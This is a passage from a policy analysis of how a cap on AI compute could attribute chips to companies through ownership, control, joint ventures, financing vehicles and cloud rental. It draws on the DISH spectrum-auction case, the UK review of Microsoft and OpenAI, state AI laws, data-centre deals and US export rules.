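But A could use loans instead of shares. Suppose a friendly investor buys all of A2's shares for $50 million, and A lends A2 the other $2.45 billion for its chips. Under the loan agreement, A2 cannot borrow elsewhere or rent chips to anyone else without A's consent. Because A holds no shares, the tiers would probably not cover the arrangement unless officials treated the loan as equity. The Federal Reserve could still act, because it kept the power to find a controlling influence from the facts of each case, according to Morrison Foerster's *Federal Reserve Issues Final Rule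 on Control Regulations*. A compute regulator needs the same power, and the DISH Network case illustrates how it would work.

### The DISH Network case

In November 2014 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began an auction of licences for radio spectrum, the frequencies that wireless networks use. To help small firms compete, it offered a 25% discount to bidders with average annual revenues of $15 million or less. The FCC also counted the revenues of any company that controlled the bidder, in law or in fact, toward that limit. Large companies therefore had a reason to bid through small ones that looked independent.

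SNR Wireless and Northstar Wireless were formed 14 and 8 days before the auction's application deadline and had no officers, directors or revenues, according to the federal appeals court ruling *SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 2017). When the auction ended in January 2015, they had won 702 of the 1,614 licences with bids of $13.3 billion, and they claimed $3.3 billion in discounts. About 98% of the money came from DISH, a satellite-television company with annual revenues of $13 billion.

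DISH also held 85% of the equity in each firm, so a test based on shares of profits or capital would probably have caught the arrangement. The firms called this a non-controlling interest because other investors formally managed them. The FCC's fixed ownership test is based on voting stock and partnership management, so the agency had to show control from the contracts. It did so in August 2015 by applying six questions it had used since 1963.

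| The FCC's question | What it found in the contracts |
|---|---|
| Who runs daily operations? | DISH managed engineering, tower construction, marketing and records. To dismiss it without cause, a firm had to give 12 months' notice and repay billions in loans. |
| Who hires and dismisses staff? | Neither firm could pay anyone more than $200,000 a year without DISH's permission. |
| Who has free use of the equipment? | DISH could choose the wireless technology. |
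| Who covers the costs? | DISH provided nearly all the money and limited other borrowing to $25 million. |
| Who receives the profits? | The firms had to repay DISH's loans before they could earn any. |
| Who makes policy? | DISH shaped the technology, the construction timetable and the bidding strategy. |

The contracts also set out how the small investors would leave. Each firm could make DISH buy it at a guaranteed rate of return during a 30-day period at the end of the fifth year. A firm that declined would face billions in debt two years later, with little revenue to pay it and no right to sell to anyone else without DISH's consent. The FCC concluded that both firms were bound to sell. It denied the discounts, and the firms paid full price for some licences and defaulted on 197 others (Congressional Research Service, 2026). They made interim default payments of about $516 million.

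In 2017 the appeals court upheld the finding of control but held that the FCC should have warned the firms that they would get no chance to fix the problem. The firms then rewrote their agreements with DISH. They ended the management contracts, removed the limit on pay, cut each firm's debt to DISH to $500 million in exchange for preferred shares, and replaced the 30-day window with two 90-day windows.

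The FCC found in 2020 that DISH was still in control, and the D.C. Circuit agreed in *Northstar Wireless, LLC and SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022). DISH could now veto any significant borrowing, and it had gained a veto over leasing the licences that it could use "for any reason or no reason". Without loans or leases, neither firm could build a network or earn money from its spectrum, and both had left it unused. A clause in the new contracts limited DISH's rights to those that FCC precedent allowed, but the court gave it no weight and looked instead at what DISH could actually do.

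The firms' behaviour also counted against them. They coordinated their bids with DISH instead of competing, and later amended their contracts in almost identical ways. Northstar had borrowed nearly $2 billion more than SNR, yet afterwards each owed exactly $500 million. The forecast that they would sell proved right. DISH bought out most of Northstar's other common shareholders in late 2020, and SNR's owners exercised their option to sell in 2021. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2023. A notice by the FCC (2026) records a settlement with DISH and the two firms over the defaulted licences, more than eleven years after the auction.

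The FCC allows an investor to veto large debts or the sale of major assets, because any prudent investor would want that power. DISH's vetoes went further, since together they let it decide whether the firms could use their spectrum at all. The same distinction works for compute. A lender that can stop A2 from selling its chips is protecting its collateral, but if it can also choose who runs models on the chips, they should count toward the lender's own cap.

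### Microsoft and OpenAI

AI partnerships are harder to classify than DISH's bidders, because the developer is usually a real business with plans of its own. The UK's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, spent 15 months on the best-known example before publishing *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). UK law recognises three levels of control: material influence over a company's policy, the ability to determine that policy (de facto control), and a controlling interest. Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The regulator had to decide whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

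Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and was its largest investor, but it had no right to appoint a director. Its strongest influence came from compute. It had been OpenAI's exclusive supplier for years, and the regulator found that this let it put significant pressure on OpenAI. The regulator also reviewed internal documents from both companies and found that their early accounts of some consent rights did not match what had happened in practice.

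The regulator also examined November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Microsoft learned of the dismissal less than an hour before it became public. It then offered to hire Altman and any staff who wanted to leave. This offer may have been essential to his return, but most of OpenAI's employees had also threatened to resign. The regulator called Microsoft an influential actor but not the driver of events.

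In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI but did not control its policy. OpenAI chose which models to develop, had raised money from others and had made deals that did not suit Microsoft. The regulator gave particular weight to recent changes that made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft for compute. The most important was announced in January 2025, six weeks before the decision, when Microsoft gave up exclusivity over most new capacity in return for a right of first refusal. The conclusion might have been different a year earlier, so a compute regulator should date its findings and revisit them when the contracts change.

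The contracts have since loosened further. Under terms that Microsoft (2026) announced in April, OpenAI can serve its products through any cloud provider, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology is no longer exclusive. Microsoft is still the primary cloud partner, and it kept a 27% stake, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from the partnership in the year to June 2026 and was owed another $6 billion at the end of that year, according to Prior's (2026) *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*.

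The legal tests lead to different results on these facts. A 50% ownership threshold would treat Microsoft and OpenAI as separate, and the UK test probably would too, since OpenAI has more freedom now than it had in 2025. The bank rules would treat Microsoft as controlling OpenAI if Microsoft's 27% stake carries votes. Even with a 5% voting stake, they would presume control unless OpenAI's annual expenses were above $241 billion, making the $24.1 billion less than a tenth of those expenses.

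The UK result suits a compute cap better. If the two companies were affiliates, every chip in Microsoft's data centres and every chip OpenAI obtained elsewhere would count toward one limit, even though Microsoft cannot decide what OpenAI trains. How to count the chips OpenAI rents from Microsoft is a separate question, which the law can settle without treating the two companies as one group. Bank-style thresholds are therefore useful for finding cases to examine, but they are too broad to determine which companies should be counted together.

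### "Affiliate" in California and New York

Two US state laws on advanced AI already add affiliates together, though they count money rather than chips. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, defines an affiliate as "a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, in the text Counsel Stack reproduces. Control can be direct or through intermediaries. The law places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

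New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same approach to affiliates as the Californian law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, with amendments that align it with California's (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Both laws could still face a federal challenge, because a December 2025 executive order told agencies to contest state AI laws that they consider too burdensome (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

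The definition covers parents, subsidiaries and sister companies, but neither law defines control. A judge could read it as a majority of the votes, as de facto control or as something in between, so A2, at 49.9%, might or might not count as controlled. This has mattered little so far because the leading developers pass the $500 million threshold without counting their affiliates' revenues. Under a cap, a narrow reading could allow a company billions of dollars' worth of extra chips.

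New York may be the first to define control, since its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, has broad power to make rules under the Act. A legislature writing a compute cap should not leave the definition to the regulator. It could keep the one-sentence formula and add that control means the power to decide what a company does with its compute, however that power arises.

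### Indicators for an inspector

An inspector who suspects that A controls A2 should ask both companies for their loan, supply, management and shareholder agreements, and for records of who used the chips. These facts point toward control:

- A supplied or guaranteed most of the money for A2's chips.
- A2 cannot borrow, sell chips or rent them to others without A's consent.
- A operates the data centre, or A2 has too few staff to operate it.
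- A chose A2's directors or senior managers, or must approve their pay.
- A provides most of A2's revenue, uses most of its machine time, or supplies most of the compute that A2 needs.
- The price A pays is well above or below the market rate.
- A2's owners can sell to A at a guaranteed profit, especially shortly before A2's debts fall due.
- A includes A2 in its consolidated accounts.
- A2 appeared shortly before A reached its cap, and its chips stand idle when A does not need them.
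- A2 and A3 have nearly identical contracts with A, or changed them in the same way at the same time.

The consent rights and the usage records deserve the most weight because they are direct evidence of who decides what the chips do. Most of the other facts have innocent explanations. Start-ups often depend on one lender or one large customer, and some funds hold large stakes without taking part in management, so passive investors need separate treatment. An equally owned joint venture can also show half of these signs for each parent.

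### Making the test faster and more predictable

Companies will object that a test of this kind is slow and unpredictable. Past cases support both objections. The UK regulator took 15 months to review one partnership, whose terms changed during the review. The DISH litigation ended when the Supreme Court refused to hear the case, more than eight years after the auction closed. A developer could finish several training runs before either process ended.

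The outcome was also hard to predict. SNR and Northstar pointed to two earlier bidders, Denali Spectrum and Salmon PCS, that had received discounts despite agreements with large investors that SNR and Northstar called materially identical to their own. In Denali's case the investor also held 85%. FCC staff had approved both applications with only the word "granted," and the court held that such unexplained approvals did not bind the agency. A company that had studied them closely could have misjudged in good faith where the line was.

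Rebuttable presumptions deal with much of this. The law would list facts that a company can check for itself, and the regulator would presume control whenever they were present, unless the company showed that it does not decide how the other's compute is used. For example, the regulator could presume control if an investor held 25% of a company's votes. Between 10% and 25%, it could presume control if the investor also used a quarter of the company's compute or had a veto over its other customers. If the investor held no shares, the regulator could presume control only if the investor both had a veto over customers and financed more than half of the chips. These figures are a starting point, and a regulator should adjust them after seeing real contracts.

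The presumption also determines which side delay hurts. A has a strong reason to send its evidence quickly if A2's chips count toward A's total from the day the listed facts are present, but it gains from prolonging the dispute if they count only after a final ruling. The FCC could withhold the discount while the firms went to court. A compute regulator has nothing comparable to withhold once the chips are running, so the law has to require that they count in the meantime.

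This would hurt some honest companies. A genuinely independent A2 might lose its largest customer because A, already at its cap, could not risk having another 100,000 chips counted. The law can reduce the damage by letting companies ask for a ruling before they sign a contract, and by requiring the regulator to answer within perhaps 60 days and publish its reasons with trade secrets removed. It should also give a company that disclosed its contracts one chance to amend them before any fine, which would avoid the problem that led to the FCC's loss in court in 2017.

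Some firms will write contracts that stay just under each threshold, with a 9.9% stake or 24% of the machine time. The regulator therefore needs to keep a general power to find control based on the facts of a case, and it should bear the burden of proof when it uses that power. Most companies would never be subject to it, because they could see from the list that they were well below the thresholds.

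## Charging compute held by joint ventures, consortia and financing vehicles

Tests of ownership and control work best when one company is in charge, but a joint venture can have several equal owners. If there are two, all of the venture's chips count toward both under the 50% threshold. If a third equal owner joins, none of them reaches 50% and the chips count toward no one. A cap therefore needs a separate attribution rule for shared compute. The rule also has to cover financing vehicles, companies that investors set up to buy a data centre or its chips and lease them to a developer.

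### Three ways to charge a shared cluster

Suppose the cap is 100,000 H100-equivalents, companies A, B and C each hold 80,000, and each owns a third of a joint venture that holds another 90,000. The law could charge the venture's chips in full to every partner, charge each partner a share, or charge only a partner that controls the venture.

| Method | A's total | Sum of the three partners' totals | Result | Largest venture these partners could have |
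|---|---|---|---|---|
| In full to every partner | 170,000 | 510,000 | All three breach the cap | 20,000 |
| A share to each partner | 110,000 | 330,000 | All three breach the cap | 60,000 |
| Controlling partner only | 80,000 | 240,000 | No breach | 100,000 |

The partners and the venture hold 330,000 chips in total. Under the controlling-partner method, all 330,000 are within the limits, because no partner controls the venture, so it counts as a fourth company with its own cap. The partners could then register a second venture and put another 100,000 chips in it. This is entity splitting, except that A has to share the extra chips with B and C.

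Charging shares prevents most of this, because every chip in the venture uses up some partner's allowance. Three partners can never hold more than 300,000 chips in total, separately or jointly. But the method does not limit how many chips are in one cluster. If A, B and C gave up their own fleets, they could set up three ventures of 100,000 chips each in a single building. Each partner's total would be 100,000, each venture would be at its own cap, and all 300,000 chips could train one model. The law should therefore treat ventures with largely the same owners as one company.

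### When double counting is a fault

Charging every partner in full counts the venture's 90,000 chips three times. Whether that is a fault depends on what the partners do with them. If they divide the machine time equally, A gets the use of 30,000 chips, and a charge of 90,000 is three times too high. If they train one model on the whole cluster and each takes a copy, A has the product of all 90,000 chips, and so do B and C. Copying a model costs almost nothing and takes nothing away from the other partners, so in that case the full charge is accurate for each of them. (Developers can also share a training run without owning anything jointly, which needs a rule of its own.)

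In national statistics, double counting is always an error. A regulator who added up the partners' totals to measure a country's compute would get 510,000 chips instead of 330,000. To avoid this, the regulator needs a second register that lists each chip once, by location.

A legislature might also double count on purpose, to discourage joint ventures. A three-way venture with 90,000 chips would use up 90,000 of each partner's allowance, or 270,000 in total, so the partners would form one only if a joint cluster were worth much more to them than separate ones. A government worried about concentrated power may want this deterrent, but it would also deter consortia that nobody worries about. If ten universities shared a 90,000-chip machine equally, each would breach the cap once it had more than 10,000 chips of its own, even though its share of the machine was equivalent to only 9,000 chips.

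A reasonable default is to charge each partner for all of the shared compute, and to reduce that to the partner's share if the partners show that they divide the machine time and do not exchange the resulting models. The partners already have the contracts and scheduling logs that would prove this. In the example, such proof would reduce A's total from 170,000 chips to 110,000, and A would still have to give up 10,000.

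### How EU merger law divides a joint venture's turnover

The European Commission faces a similar problem when it adds up the turnover of merging companies. If those companies have a joint venture together, Article 5(5) of the EU Merger Regulation divides the venture's outside sales equally among them. The Commission does the same for ventures with other partners, dividing the sales by the number of parents that jointly control the venture, whatever their shareholdings. If A owned 50% of the 90,000-chip venture, B 30% and C 20%, and each could veto the venture's budget and business plan, this method would charge each of them 30,000 chips.

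An equal split is simple, but A could lower its total in two ways. First, it could agree with its two partners to decide by simple majority. Joint control normally depends on vetoes, and under majority voting any two partners can outvote the third, so the Commission would usually find that nobody has joint control. None of the 90,000 chips would then count toward any partner. Second, A could give small stakes with vetoes to friendly investors, since each new controlling parent reduces everyone else's portion. A cap that borrows the equal split should charge each partner the larger of its equal portion and its ownership share, whether or not it has a veto.

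Article 5(5) also leaves out sales between the venture and its parents, because counting them would inflate the group's turnover. A compute cap should not copy this exclusion, since the parents' own use of the chips is the main thing it has to count.

When the joint venture is itself the buyer in a merger, the Commission instead adds both parents' turnover to the venture's own, as Noerr's *Turnover calculation of joint ventures in EU merger control* explains. If an inspector counted chips this way, starting from the venture would give 330,000, its own 90,000 plus the three partners' 240,000. Starting from A would give 110,000. The law has to specify which total the inspector compares with the cap.

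The EU sometimes treats a joint venture's parents, rather than the venture, as the buyers. The cement makers HeidelbergCement and Schwenk Zement agreed to buy businesses from a rival, Cemex, through a joint venture. The EU's General Court held that the parents were the real buyers because they had valued the deal, negotiated its structure and set the price, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Jurisdictional issues in deals involving joint ventures*. The law firm Willkie (2020) notes that the target was too small to meet the turnover thresholds, so a purchase by the venture would not have triggered a review by the Commission, but a purchase by the two parents did. Similarly, if A chose the chips, negotiated with Nvidia and decided the size of the cluster, a compute inspector has good reason to treat the purchase as A's own.

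### Consolidation in company accounts

Accounting rules require a parent company's consolidated accounts to include the assets and debts of every company it controls. Under IFRS 10, the international standard that companies in the EU, the UK and many other countries follow, an investor controls a company if it has power over the activities that most affect the company's returns, its own returns vary with the company's results, and it can use that power to affect its own returns.

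The United States has a similar test for variable interest entities. These are companies whose share register doesn't show who is in charge, because the shareholders have put in too little money or have too little say. The entity's "primary beneficiary" must consolidate it. This is the company that has the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic results and also stands to bear losses or receive benefits that could be significant to the entity.

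The US rules followed the collapse of Enron, an energy trader, in December 2001. Enron had moved debts and weak investments into separate vehicles. At the time, a company could leave such a vehicle out of its accounts if an independent investor controlled it and had put up equity worth at least 3% of the vehicle's assets. One Enron vehicle, Chewco, failed even this test. When Enron corrected its accounts, it added more than $500 million to its reported debt for each year from 1997 to 2000. In 2003 the US accounting standard-setter introduced a test of who would bear most of a vehicle's losses or receive most of its gains, and in 2009 replaced it with the present test of power and exposure.

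The 3% convention shows why a cap should not exempt a vehicle for having a fixed share of outside money. At $25,000 a chip, 90,000 chips cost $2.25 billion, and 3% of that is $67.5 million. If a cap exempted vehicles at that threshold, A could easily find an investor to supply the money.

Accounting consolidation works like the controlling-partner method. No partner can direct the three-way venture alone, so none consolidates it, and A's total would be 80,000 based on its accounts. If A consolidates a vehicle, a regulator can safely charge the vehicle's chips to A. Not consolidating a vehicle is much weaker evidence that its chips shouldn't be charged to A, as Meta's largest data centre project illustrates.

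### Meta's Hyperion venture

In October 2025, Meta put its Hyperion campus in Louisiana into a joint venture (Meta, 2025). Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. The buildings and their power, cooling and connectivity will cost about $27 billion, which the partners are paying in proportion to their stakes. Meta manages the construction and will lease the whole campus from the venture.

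The leases start in 2029, according to Meta's report for the first quarter of 2026. Each runs for four years at first, and Meta can renew it for up to 20 years in total. Meta has also guaranteed the property's value. If it leaves and certain conditions are met, it must pay any shortfall between the property's value at that time and a guaranteed amount, which starts at about $28 billion for the whole campus and falls over time. Meta puts its maximum loss at $45.99 billion, which is more than the campus costs to build because it includes the lease payments and Meta's own investment as well as the guarantee.

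Despite this exposure, Meta does not consolidate the venture. It concluded that it has no power over the decisions that most affect the venture's results, which are finding future tenants and selling buildings. Meta's auditor, Ernst & Young, singled out this judgement in its audit report, according to Wallstreetcn's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated!* (2026). Auditors flag difficult judgements this way even when they accept them.

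Meta's reasoning may be sound for financial accounts, whose readers want to know who gains or loses if the campus changes in value. Under a compute cap, the activity that matters is deciding what runs on the chips. A drafter could keep the accounting test, which requires both power and exposure, but name that activity in the law so that a company could not choose a different one. Meta would then meet both parts of the test.

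The Hyperion venture itself may hold no chips to count under a cap. Its announced budget does not mention chips, so Meta will presumably install its own, which would count toward Meta's total because Meta owns them. But A could set up a similar venture that does own chips. Suppose a fund owns 80% of a vehicle with 90,000 chips, and A owns the other 20% and leases all of the chips. Charging by ownership would add only 18,000 chips to A's own 80,000, so A would be under the cap at 98,000 while running 170,000.

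In July 2026, Meta (2026) announced a similar venture with the investment firm BlackRock for a one-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas. BlackRock's funds will own 80%, and Meta will lease the entire campus and guarantee its value up to about $13 billion. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* gives upper limits of 0.3 gigawatts and 0.3 million H100-equivalents for a site in Ohio. At that ratio, El Paso could hold about a million H100-equivalents, ten times the cap in the example. Meta also raised its planned investment at Hyperion to more than $50 billion in July, according to Deutscher's *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+* (2026).

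### The vehicle that bought chips for xAI

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which SpaceX acquired in February 2026, uses a vehicle that owns the chips themselves. An xAI subsidiary leases computing equipment from the investment firm Valor Equity Partners and its affiliates under three contracts. The payments total about $20.2 billion over the life of the leases, according to SpaceX's June 2026 prospectus, and SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees them. Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board.

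One plan for the financing combined up to $12.5 billion of debt with about $7.5 billion of equity, of which as much as $2 billion was to come from Nvidia, according to crypto.news' *SpaceX related party maze puts Valor and Musk in creditors spotlight*. The investment firm Apollo separately announced $3.5 billion toward a $5.4 billion purchase of hardware, including Nvidia's GB200 chips. At the $25,000 per H100-equivalent assumed for Company A, $5.4 billion would buy about 216,000 H100-equivalents, so this purchase alone could be more than twice the cap.

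Charging by ownership would produce a strange result here. Nvidia could be charged for up to 27% of the vehicle's chips, in line with its equity, although it had only sold them and helped to finance the sale. The other investors would be charged for the rest, and xAI would be charged for none unless it also held a stake.

SpaceX's accounting is more sensible. The company recorded the Valor lease as $4.5 billion of debt at the end of 2025, Pau and Weinberg reported in *SpaceX Debt Jumped to $23 Billion Last Year*. It treated the leases as loans because its subsidiary had kept control of the chips, according to JBizNews' *Musk Ally Gracias Poised for $100 Billion SpaceX Windfall*.

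The length of the leases may also help explain why SpaceX's arrangement appears on its balance sheet and Meta's venture does not. The financing plan for xAI's chips had a five-year lease, which covers much of a chip's useful life, while the Hyperion buildings will last much longer than Meta's four-year lease. If a cap relied on company accounts, A would have a reason to lease chips for shorter terms, with renewal options and a guarantee, as Meta did for the buildings.

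According to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*, SpaceX also sells computing power to Anthropic and Google. Some of the chips it controls may therefore be running other companies' models, which is a matter for the rules on cloud rental.

### Stargate

Stargate is a joint project of OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and others, with a goal of spending $500 billion on AI infrastructure in the United States over four years. Ownership varies from site to site. Crusoe, a data centre developer, and Blue Owl own the first site, in Abilene, Texas, and lease it to Oracle for 15 years, according to a 2025 press report quoted by the commentator Siegler. Oracle was to buy about 400,000 GB200 chips and lease the computing power to OpenAI. Each GB200 processor has the computing power of roughly two and a half H100s, so the total is about a million H100-equivalents, or twice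 that if the 400,000 figure refers to Nvidia's two-processor units.

The company named Stargate had not invested in Abilene at the time of that report. A rule that counted only Stargate's assets toward its shareholders' limits would therefore have missed Abilene, the project's first site. Inspectors need to trace the chips at each site, whatever the partners call the project.

At another campus, OpenAI is both the tenant and an investor in the landlord. OpenAI and SoftBank put $1 billion into SoftBank's energy company, SB Energy, in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, SoftBank Invest $1 Billion in Stargate Partner SB Energy* (2026). In August OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, as Deutscher reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (2026). SoftBank is also one of OpenAI's largest investors. At Epoch AI's ratio, a full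 campus would hold around ten million H100-equivalents. If SB Energy owned the chips, charging by ownership would assign most of them to SoftBank, while charging by use would assign them all to OpenAI.

Compute could also be charged to the companies that lend money for it or guarantee the loans. Nvidia might guarantee a $250 billion loan for a new OpenAI campus, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026). EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* reports that Oracle's funding for the contract includes credit from its suppliers. In both cases, the chips should count toward the guarantor's or lender's total only if that company also decides what runs on them. If OpenAI defaulted and Nvidia took over the capacity, the chips should count toward Nvidia's total from that day.

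Tenants can also change before a building opens. In March 2026 Microsoft took over a data centre expansion in Texas after OpenAI backed away, according to the Associated Press' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026). The regulator should therefore charge the compute to whoever holds the rights to it on the day of the count, and require companies to report every transfer.

### Who each method would charge

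The table treats each project's listed owner as the owner of its chips, except at Abilene, where the reports name a separate chip owner. Charging every owner in full would count all of a project's compute toward each owner's limit, while charging by share would divide it among them.

| Structure and last reported size | Owner | Lessee or user | Guarantor | Charge under the controlling-partner method |
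|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperion: $27 billion venture, within a planned investment of over $50 billion | Blue Owl's funds 80%, Meta 20% | Meta | Meta, up to about $28 billion | Probably Blue Owl's funds, and not Meta on its own accounting |
| El Paso: $14 billion, 1 gigawatt | BlackRock's funds 80%, Meta 20% | Meta | Meta, up to about $13 billion | Probably BlackRock's funds |
| xAI's chips: $20.2 billion in lease payments | Valor's vehicle and its investors | xAI, part of SpaceX | SpaceX or a subsidiary | SpaceX on its own accounting, Valor on a test of ownership |
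| Stargate, Abilene: about 400,000 GB200 chips (2025 figure) | Crusoe and Blue Owl (site), Oracle (chips) | OpenAI | None named | Oracle |
| OpenAI's leased campus: 10 gigawatts | SB Energy, part of SoftBank | OpenAI | None confirmed | SoftBank |

In every row, a charge based on the right to use the compute would fall on the AI developer. That makes it the best starting point for financing vehicles. For a joint venture among developers, the rule also has to deal with partners who all have access. A drafter could combine the two cases as follows:

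1. Charge the whole of a vehicle's compute to every owner or lessee that has a right to use it or to receive models trained on it.
2. If those companies prove that they divide the machine time and keep their models separate, reduce each one's charge to its ownership share or its share of the machine time, whichever is larger.
3. Charge nothing to an investor, lender or guarantor that has no access to the compute or the models and no say in what runs.
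4. If some of the compute is still not charged to anyone, charge it to the company that manages the vehicle.

Under this rule, A's total in the copy of Hyperion is 170,000 because A leases every chip, and none are charged to the fund that financed the vehicle and owns 80% of it. The exemption for investors is the part of the rule most open to abuse, since a developer could pose as a passive investor and receive the trained model under a side agreement. Each exempt investor should therefore have to certify that it has no such agreement, and should lose the exemption for all its holdings if the certificate is false.

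## Charging rented compute to the owner, the operator or the user

Most developers that rent compute rent part of a cloud company's fleet, by the hour or by the year, alongside many other customers, rather than leasing a whole campus as Meta does. Suppose A owns 80,000 H100-equivalents and rents another 60,000 from E, an independent cloud company that owns 100,000. A has no shares in E, appoints none of its directors and cannot veto its loans. Under every ownership and control test so far, A and E are separate companies and neither owns more than the cap allows, even though A decides how 140,000 H100-equivalents are used.

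Those tests identify who controls a company, but A needs to control only the chips, and a rental contract gives it that control for as long as the contract lasts. Treating E as A's affiliate would overstate A's total by adding all of E's chips, including 40,000 that A has no right to use.

### How the choice changes the totals

The law can count rented chips toward the limit of the company that owns them, the company that uses them, or both. The table is based on the assumption that E uses its other 40,000 chips itself.

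| Who is charged | A's total | E's total | Sum | Result under a cap of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 80,000 | 100,000 | 180,000 | No breach |
| User | 140,000 | 40,000 | 180,000 | A is 40,000 over |
| Both | 140,000 | 100,000 | 240,000 | A is 40,000 over, and 60,000 chips count twice |

Charging the owner is the easiest method to administer, because chips have invoices and serial numbers, but it is the worst for cloud companies. E is at the cap and cannot buy another chip, even if its customers are a thousand small firms with a few dozen chips each. The largest cloud companies would have to shrink or break up. A higher cap for them would avoid that, but it would again let A get around the cap by renting, because A's own total would stay at 80,000.

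Charging both has the same effect on E and also catches A. Each rented chip then counts against two companies' limits, which might suit a government that wanted to slow overall compute growth. For any other purpose, it mostly hurts small customers, because E has to ration a fixed fleet among them.

Charging the user lets E grow as long as no single customer exceeds the cap. It also fits the rule for financing vehicles, which charges whoever has the right to use the compute. For example, the chips SpaceX rents to Anthropic and Google would count toward those companies' totals, not SpaceX's.

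If rented compute is charged to the user, the law has to define the user, and the best definition is the company that decides what the chips run. If E rents to a reseller and the reseller rents to A, the user is A. If A runs a chatbot on those chips and a bank's staff type questions into it, the user is still A, because the bank receives answers but cannot make the chips run anything else.

Chips that a cloud company has not rented out should count toward its total if it or an affiliate trains large models. Otherwise, a cloud company that also develops models could keep 200,000 chips off the market and train on them without their counting toward anyone's limit. A company that only rents out compute could leave unrented chips out of its total, provided that inspectors can check its usage records.

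The operator, the company that runs the data centre, is often also the owner, as E is here. Where they differ, counting the chips toward the operator would be no better than counting them toward the owner, because A's total would still be 80,000. A good rule would count the chips toward the user but make the operator report them, because an operator like E knows which account used which chips on which day, while a leasing company that only owns the chips may not.

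### Peak, average and reserved use

A company's owned fleet changes slowly, but its rented compute can change within an hour. Suppose A reserves E's 60,000 chips for a year but runs jobs on them for two months. Its use of those chips peaks at 60,000 and averages 10,000 over the year. A also has 80,000 chips of its own, so its total is 140,000 at the peak and 90,000 on average. A cap on the annual average would therefore let A use 140,000 chips for two months, long enough for a large training run.

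Peak use has the opposite fault, because if the regulator measured it minute by minute, a half-hour test on 60,000 chips would count as much as using them for a year. Reserved capacity is easy to check because it is in the contract, but a customer can avoid being counted by reserving nothing and renting whatever chips are free that day.

A workable compromise is to count toward A's limit the larger of its reserved capacity and its highest average use over any seven days. A short test would then add little to A's total, a two-month run would count in full, and a large reservation would use up A's allowance even while idle. Cloud companies that bill by the chip-hour already have the data.

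### The US remote-access rule of November 2026

US export controls long treated rental as outside their scope. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could therefore rent one abroad. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, describes one supplier, the Singapore-based company Megaspeed, which provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. (US officials also suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China itself.)

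Officials had tried limits based on the user before, but only for data centres that applied for special approval. Under a 2024 programme, the agency could forbid an approved data centre from supplying computing power "above prohibited thresholds to entities or countries of concern" (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). A few months later, the AI Diffusion Rule mostly measured companies by the chips they owned.

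The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will give "covered" customers more than 12 million TPP of computing power, equivalent to about 760 H100s. A customer is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking. Officials decide on applications case by case.

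Under the ultimate-parent test, a Chinese developer cannot avoid the November rule by renting chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* reports earlier guidance that the licence requirement for buying chips already depended on where the buyer's ultimate parent was headquartered. The November rule extends this test to companies that rent chips.

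The rule covers "direct or indirect access" and compute supplied "to or for" a covered company. If E rents chips to an independent reseller whose customer is a Chinese developer, that developer has indirect access to E's data centre. The word "for" seems to cover a contractor that runs a training job on the developer's behalf. A compute cap needs to cover both indirect access and work done on a company's behalf, because A could otherwise avoid the cap by using E's compute through a reseller or a contractor.

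The requirement also continues after the chips arrive. If a data centre later begins serving covered customers above the threshold, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must obtain a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster adds that the control covers foreign-made servers however small their share of US content. The agency has thus done roughly what a cap should do, which is to measure compute by who uses it and put the legal duty on the companies that supply it.

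#### Recommender systems

No licence is needed for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show. The agency's reason is that these functions do not pose the same threat to national security.

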